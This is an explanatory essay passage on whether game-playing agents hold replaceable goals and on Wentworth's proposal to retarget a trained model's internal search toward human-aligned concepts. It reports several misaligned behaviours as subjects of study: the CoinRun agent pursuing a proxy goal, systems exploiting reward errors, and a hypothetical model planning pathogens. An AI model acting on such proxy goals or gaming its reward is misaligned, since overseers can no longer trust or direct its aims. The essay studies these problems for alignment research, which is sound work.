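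The search and the scoring rule together pick out checkmates reliably, but they don't connect checkmate to anything outside the game. Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007) quotes an essay in which Dennett wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers didn't know when to accept a draw. He added that the computers of the time couldn't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing. Chess programs already had the contempt factor, which sets how much a draw is worth, but a person had to choose its value.

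In the same essay, *Higher Games* in MIT Technology Review, Dennett also argued that there was no evidence yet that Kasparov's brain found moves in a very different way from Deep Blue. He thought that saying Kasparov used intuition meant only that Kasparov didn't know how the good moves came to him. If Dennett was right, ranking results may be part of what a person does when trying to win. But a person can also use the idea of winning for other purposes, such as deciding that a game isn't worth winning, while a rule that only scores finished games has one use. Clark's second dimension, variety of use, captures this difference.

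The test can't fully determine what the goal is, either. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants cheese, this particular piece of cheese or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a trained chess network might be aiming for checkmate or for any position in which the opponent has no legal move. An experimenter could distinguish these by offering the network a stalemate, but other descriptions would still fit its choices. Each new test of a state found inside a network rules out only some of the possible descriptions, whereas an experimenter can see what a handwritten scoring rule rewards by reading it.

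### Other ways to define a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The tic-tac-toe searcher fits this definition, even on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The thermostat and the two dictionaries don't, because none of them searches. The definition avoids several of the test's counterexamples, but it depends on the word "explicitly", which Kirsh and Steiner interpret differently. A planner whose goal is spread across its weights could count as an optimizer on one reading but not the other.

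In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that use reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, even without an internal search. Systems that search ahead with a model of the environment are capable of a further kind, which one could reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, a model-free agent that fails the test may still be an agent.

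Behavioural accounts go further and require no inner goal at all. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They compare two predictions of each action, one that assumes the system is pursuing a given objective with some level of skill, and one that assumes random choice:

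score = average of [log P(action, if pursuing the objective) - log P(action, if random)]

The skill level is the one that gives the best predictions. In sequences of decisions, the differences add up.

In their example, cheese is to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it -1. The best prediction of the mouse's choice also gives the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or -0.50. Predicting a random choice gives ln 0.5, or -0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two options.

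A search and a dictionary that make the same moves get the same score, so the measure can't replace the test. It can help judge the behaviour after an edit, but only with a correction. MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to stay the same when the objective is multiplied by any nonzero number, including -1. Suppose missing the cheese becomes worth +1 and getting it -1, but the mouse keeps walking to the cheese every time. Its score for the new objective is still 0.69, the same as if it now missed the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version that would make this -0.69, and a test that inverts the winning rule would need that version.

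They also point out that the score depends on the situations researchers observe the agent in and the variables they measure. For example, any agent that never acts at random looks perfectly directed toward performing its own actions. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict the behaviour, and that looking inside a network could have advantages over observing what it does. Replacing an objective combines both approaches, because the experimenter changes an internal state and then checks which objective best predicts the new behaviour.

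Rajcic and Søgaard reply that any such score measures how well a particular model fits the agent, not an objective property of the agent, and that another model might give another answer. They imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A model of one agent in a fixed environment leaves out this reasoning about the other agent, and models that include it quickly become too complicated to compute. The same problem arises in board games, where a program's moves may look like poor play for one objective or good play against an opponent whose aim the researcher has misjudged.

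They don't reject such measures altogether if researchers are open about the assumptions. Their objection also weakens a claim about an agent's exact goal more than it weakens a comparison. If the new objective predicts an agent's moves much better after an edit than before it, and the model is the same both times, the edit has changed something in the agent.

### A graded test

Several of the problems are matters of degree, so it makes sense to record how well an agent passes. It seems worth measuring the range of new objectives the agent can take, how quickly its behaviour changes, how much of its skill it keeps, and whether one edit works in every position.

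| What the experimenter changes | Range | Speed | Skill kept | One edit for all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's setting | Temperatures | Immediate | All | Yes |
| The switch between two dictionaries | Two objectives | Immediate | All | Yes |
| The scoring rule in a full search | Any score for finished games | As long as the new search takes | All | Yes |
| The rules code in AlphaZero | Any score for finished games | Immediate near the end of a game | Little in the opening | No |
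| The weights in successor features | Any weighting of known features | Immediate | Depends on the stored policies | Partly |

The thermostat does better than AlphaZero in three of the four columns, so adding them up would misleadingly rank it higher. Range is the most informative column about whether an agent uses a description of its objective, but counting objectives is a poor way to measure it. A thermostat that runs from 5 to 30 degrees in steps of a tenth has 251 settings and the dictionaries have two, yet neither can pursue a different kind of objective. A better measure is how much preparation someone has to do for each new objective and how much that objective differs from the old ones. A thermostat needs no preparation for a new temperature but can't take any other kind of goal. The dictionaries need thousands of new entries for each objective, while the search needs only a new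 rule.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the objective chosen. MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal region in a small gridworld from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score for reaching the region fell as the region grew, because more ways of acting would have reached it. A hard objective therefore gives better evidence, but an agent may fail it for lack of skill.

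One approach is to measure skill separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates what an agent can do in controlled settings, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares it with what the agent does. A retargeted game program that played as well as its knowledge of the new game allowed would do well on this comparison, even if it lost every game to a specialist.

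The best way to tell a change of objective from a change of plan is to check whether one edit works in every position. The edits to the Sokoban network's routes had to fit each level, whereas a new scoring rule stays the same in every position. An experimenter can measure this as the share of positions in which the agent's move suits the new objective, counting only those where the old objective required a different move. In Nim, for example, a program that ignored the misère rule would still choose correctly in nearly every position with large heaps and make mistakes only at the end of the game.

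## The proposal to retarget a trained model's search

An experimenter can retarget AlphaZero near the end of a game because its designers wrote the search and kept the winning condition in separate code. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed doing something similar to systems that learned to search during training. His proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes how developers could use interpretability tools, which relate a network's internal numbers to what it does, to find such a search and give it a new target.

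Wentworth's proposal concerns inner alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the objective it was trained on instead of something that merely coincided with that objective in training. The CoinRun agent failed at this. It was rewarded for coins but learned to run to the right. Alignment researchers often treat inner alignment as one of two parts of their problem. The other is outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective to train a system on.

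### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth first assumes that a capable model will have an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). This assumption relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that certain ways of summarizing the world are useful to almost anything that has to predict it. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates this with gas in a box. Collisions soon make the movements of individual molecules unpredictable, and the best predictions then depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all base their best predictions on these three quantities.

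He also assumes that the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is correct and that training will produce a general-purpose search, one that can work toward many different targets. Developers could then align the model in three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept of the desired target.
2. Find its search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

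Suppose the trained weights contain both knowledge K and a target G, and the model's plan in situation s is

plan = search(s, K, G)

Retargeting replaces G with c, a concept that is already part of K. The misère edit to a tic-tac-toe rule file worked this way. The file already defined a completed line, so the experimenter only had to change the value of completing one. But people wrote that file. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where K and G are stored or whether they are separate.

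Wentworth claims that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the target directly, though they would still have to choose the right one. He thinks they would probably have to build the target from several of the model's concepts and repeat the edit during training, so that the model didn't become dangerous before they retargeted it. They would also have to test which targets the model can express. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He recommends the method as a baseline for judging more complicated schemes, but doesn't consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

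Wentworth suggests that a model with no retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The games give some reason to doubt this. A chess network without search reached grandmaster level against people in fast games, and nobody has found a replaceable target in it. Great skill in one domain evidently doesn't require a replaceable target, though chess can't show whether the broader abilities that worry Wentworth require one.

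### Whether training would produce such a search

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He called the proposal an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated schemes, such as debate, for two reasons. They don't assume that the model contains a retargetable search, and he thought the systems that matter probably wouldn't contain one. They also provide some benefit even when interpretability tools are weak. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if the tools reveal little else. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points.

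The experiments on game networks support Shah's second reason. Researchers who only partly understood the maze network could change where the agent went but not its goal, and subtracting the "cheese vector" only made the agent act as if the cheese weren't there. A developer with similarly limited tools could mistake an edit to a model's belief for an edit to its goal.

Shah doubted that such a search would exist. When asked why, he said that this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak arguments in its favour. He also argued that search is inefficient. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing how the model chooses among them might not help.

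Wentworth explained why he expected trained models to contain a search in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He argues that training favours compact solutions, which are easier to find because they use fewer of a network's weights and leave the rest free to vary. If the training problems are varied, one general procedure is more compact than many specialised ones. He adds that search tends to break a problem into smaller problems, each with its own goal, so it is useful for the same search to accept different goals.

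The Sokoban network is partly evidence against both Shah's and Wentworth's views. It learned to plan although nobody built planning into it, so it is more plausible than Shah suggested that training produces something like search. But researchers found no separate state that held its objective. Wentworth could reply that the network was trained on only one kind of goal, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to develop a replaceable one.

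Another, more basic obstacle to finding the search could be that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but little idea what other forms search could take inside a network, as *Searching for Search* (2022) points out. In Sokoban, the search consisted of routes that grew square by square and suppressed each other, without a list of plans or a step that scored them.

### Heuristics for more than one goal

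Wentworth thought Shah was treating search as guesswork followed by checking, and gave A* as a counterexample. A* finds a short path by always extending the route with the lowest value of

steps taken so far + h

where h is a heuristic, an estimate of the steps remaining. A good estimate lets it ignore most of the maze.

Shah answered that A* illustrates his concern, because a developer would have to change both the goal and the heuristic to redirect it. He expected powerful systems to rely on heuristics even more specific to their goals than those of today's systems.

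Wentworth replied that a program can derive heuristics by relaxing a problem, or ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance can serve as the heuristic h in the real maze. Suppose the agent is 3 squares east and 4 north of the bottom left corner, and the goal is 9 east and 12 north of it. Then h is 10. If the goal moves to the corner, h becomes 5. The formula takes the goal as an input, so it does not have to be relearned, whereas a stored table of distances to the old goal would not work for the new one.

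He added that heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time can start planning almost any activity, such as a shopping trip or a film, by looking for a gap in the calendar.

Wentworth is clearly right about mazes. The planner that measures the distance between predicted and desired images also uses one formula for every goal, and it adapted when researchers told it to avoid a state instead of reaching it. But relaxation is much less useful in chess. A program that assumes its opponent will cooperate would find that Black can give checkmate on the second move of the game, which barely helps it estimate Black's chances. AlphaZero's learned leaf evaluations and priors are far more informative, and they are specific to the old objective, as Shah described.

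For the networks that played Misère Hex, knowledge of ordinary Hex was often useful, but only after further training. This suggests that a heuristic can contain a great deal about the environment in a form that can't immediately be used for a new goal.

### Changing only the outermost call

Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. The first has a search subroutine and another part that decides which problems to give it, and Shah thought most of the alignment work would concern that other part. The second is a single large search with a fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that one goal. He also doubted that one could easily retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the brain.

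Wentworth said he meant roughly the first, with the choice of subproblems happening mostly inside the search. He thought one could probably retarget a human, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. People already take on quite arbitrary tasks. His example was a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. He conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored solutions instead of searching.

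This surprised Shah, who had assumed they were discussing the second kind of system. If some part of the model keeps choosing new goals for the search, he asked, would developers replace that part with a fixed concept of human values? And if this didn't severely impair the model, why wouldn't training already have put in a fixed concept of reward?

Wentworth's answer was that developers should change only the outermost call. A simple planner shows what he meant:

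```
plan(goal):
    if one action achieves goal:   return that action
    subgoals = steps that would lead to goal
    return [plan(g) for each g in subgoals]

plan(TARGET)
```

To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, the program might call itself to plan the leg to San Francisco. Someone who wanted to go to Denver instead of Seattle would change `TARGET` without changing the other calls. If every call had Denver as its goal, the program could never plan a stop along the way.

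Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

Two difficulties remain. First, if the model learned which steps are promising while pursuing the old target, the line that proposes subgoals will keep proposing those steps, as AlphaZero's prior does with moves. Second, Shah's question about training applies to the outermost goal. Breaking problems down explains why a search would accept different goals for its inner calls, but the outermost goal never changes in training, so a network could handle it with special-purpose weights. The Sokoban network seems to have done this, since its weights start routes at the targets.

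### Stockfish and the pawns

The alignment researcher Mark Xu raised a related objection in the same discussion. Stockfish combines a search that can be retargeted with shortcuts that are only good for winning. If its goal were changed to maximizing the number of pawns it ever has, its evaluations would no longer help it choose which moves to examine, and its endgame tables would be useless. Xu doubted that equally good shortcuts must exist for the new goal, and thought that finding them would probably require a separate learning process. He concluded that even an AI system with a concept of human values would likewise need considerable work before it could estimate how an action affects those values in the long run.

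(Taken literally, his example is too easy. Each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so Stockfish would achieve the maximum before its first move. The objection applies if the goal is to finish with as many pawns as possible.)

Another commenter asked whether Xu expected trained systems to be the best possible optimizers for their objective. Xu said no, but he said training would push them toward specialization because specialized methods can be much faster. He compared sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm. For ten items, shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

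The comparison with quicksort supports Wentworth as much as Xu. Quicksort is specialized for sorting, but it can sort in any order because the rule for comparing two items is an input. A programmer can reverse the order by reversing that rule, without losing speed. So an efficient method can be specific to a type of problem without being specific to one goal. Some of Stockfish's components, such as its fast move generator, would also still work if its goal were to protect pawns.

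Wentworth largely accepted that specialized systems would be faster at their tasks. But he thought most of the danger would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that a system too specialized to take on new goals wouldn't be AGI. Xu replied that a general system need not be equally good at everything. People are general, yet they find it much easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. They also build special tools for difficult tasks, and he expected general AI systems to do the same.

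Another commenter said that a retargeted system need not be as good at its new goal as it was at the old one. If developers could retarget all the relevant systems, they might pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought that even moderate competition would make this inefficiency matter, because the gap in performance could be like the one between an outdated machine learning method and a modern one.

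This exchange separates the claim that developers can change a system's target from the claim that the system remains competent afterward. The phrase "retarget the search" tends to combine them. Both are true of a full game-tree search, given enough time. The first is partly true of AlphaZero, since its search scores finished games by the new rule, but AlphaZero loses much of its skill wherever it relies on estimates learned under the old rule. Xu's objection concerns only competence, and the evidence mostly supports it. He probably overstated how separate the new learning must be, given how well some Hex networks played Misère Hex after retraining.

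The frozen Hex networks each scored zero against a specialist in a zero-sum game, the most competitive kind of setting. These scores don't settle the argument about competition, because a retargeted system without specialized rivals might still be useful with much less skill.

Finally, a commenter suggested that finding a model's target would be useful even if nobody could change it, because developers could restart training with different settings and check the target again. CoinRun offers some support for this, since once researchers knew that the agent was running to the right, they could largely correct the problem by moving the coin in a few training levels. However, they had discovered the problem by watching the agent rather than by reading a target from its network.

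### A direct attempt in Craftax

Most experiments on game networks don't test Wentworth's argument well, because each network trained on a single goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to meet his conditions more closely. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and gets rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. To make a pickaxe, for instance, it needs a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent is a model-free network with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

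The first approach was to look for a goal in the agent's activations. Linear probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the game state. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The post concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe result alone is weak evidence for this, because a probe can't distinguish a stored goal from a good representation of the situation when the game state already shows what a sensible player would do next. The failed edits are stronger evidence, though they rule out only the directions that these probes found.

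The second approach changed the weights. The agent trained for another 50 million steps on a new reward, such as one only for killing cows. The experimenter then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained agent on the new reward. Combining the weights for two rewards usually produced an agent that pursued both.

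This differs from retargeting because each set of weights came from training on the goal in question. It most resembles the tic-tac-toe program with two dictionaries and a switch, which needs a new dictionary for each further objective. Most of the rewards were also for things the agent had already learned to do. The post suggests that the edits may have strengthened existing reflexes, such as those for gathering coal, and reports no sign of long-term reasoning that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal. It adds that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, because their training text may have taught them about almost any goal a developer would want.

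### Pointing at a concept

Even a perfectly retargetable search needs a target. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) distinguishes locating whatever sets the search's goal from deciding what the goal should be and from finding how the agent encodes it. Games largely avoid the last problem, because someone who inverts the rule for checkmate can read exactly which positions count as checkmate.

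A learned concept may be only as precise as training required. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always beside the end wall, so a single concept could have been enough for both. A developer who made this concept the goal of a search would see the agent collect coins as intended until a level put the coin somewhere else. The network would contain nothing to distinguish the coin from the wall as the intended goal.

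In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes discusses Wentworth's proposal alongside his own similar plan from 2023, which he has become more pessimistic about. Both plans install a desire directly and then limit further changes to it. This avoids a common failure of training by reward, where a system learns to exploit errors in the reward. But Byrnes argues that a concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the system learns more. A new technology might fit some of the associations well and others badly, and the system would have to decide which ones matter.

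Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend naturally to new cases. An AI system without those reactions would have only the associations. He knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the system could create, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous systems.

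Tests on frozen game programs can't reveal this difficulty because the programs' concepts don't change. Wentworth anticipated part of it in 2022, warning that a target could stop working if the model's way of describing the world changed.

Wentworth has kept the proposal as his goal. *The Plan* (2023) ends with searching a model's concepts for a good target and then retargeting the search, and the December 2025 update ends the same way. The research has concentrated on the first assumption. Wentworth reports progress on which features of physical systems make good abstractions, but he says that how networks represent them is a wide-open question, so the first of his three steps still lacks a reliable method.

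Commenters on the 2025 update questioned both assumptions. One argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. Another thought that values are spread so messily through a mind that replacing them might be as hard as writing a new one. This commenter imagined someone alone on an island for 50 years and asked what small brain edit would keep that person working on one mathematical problem. The person would eventually wonder why they were doing it, and an edit that removed such questions might also remove the curiosity needed to solve the problem.

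A third commenter replied that people can easily work out what they would do with quite different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than their real ones. The ability to plan therefore seems largely independent of the goal, at least over short periods. The commenter with the island example agreed about short periods and, after more thought, became somewhat more optimistic about long ones, at least for well-defined research problems. The game experiments test only short periods, since a match ends after a limited number of moves and a program with frozen weights does not revise its objective.
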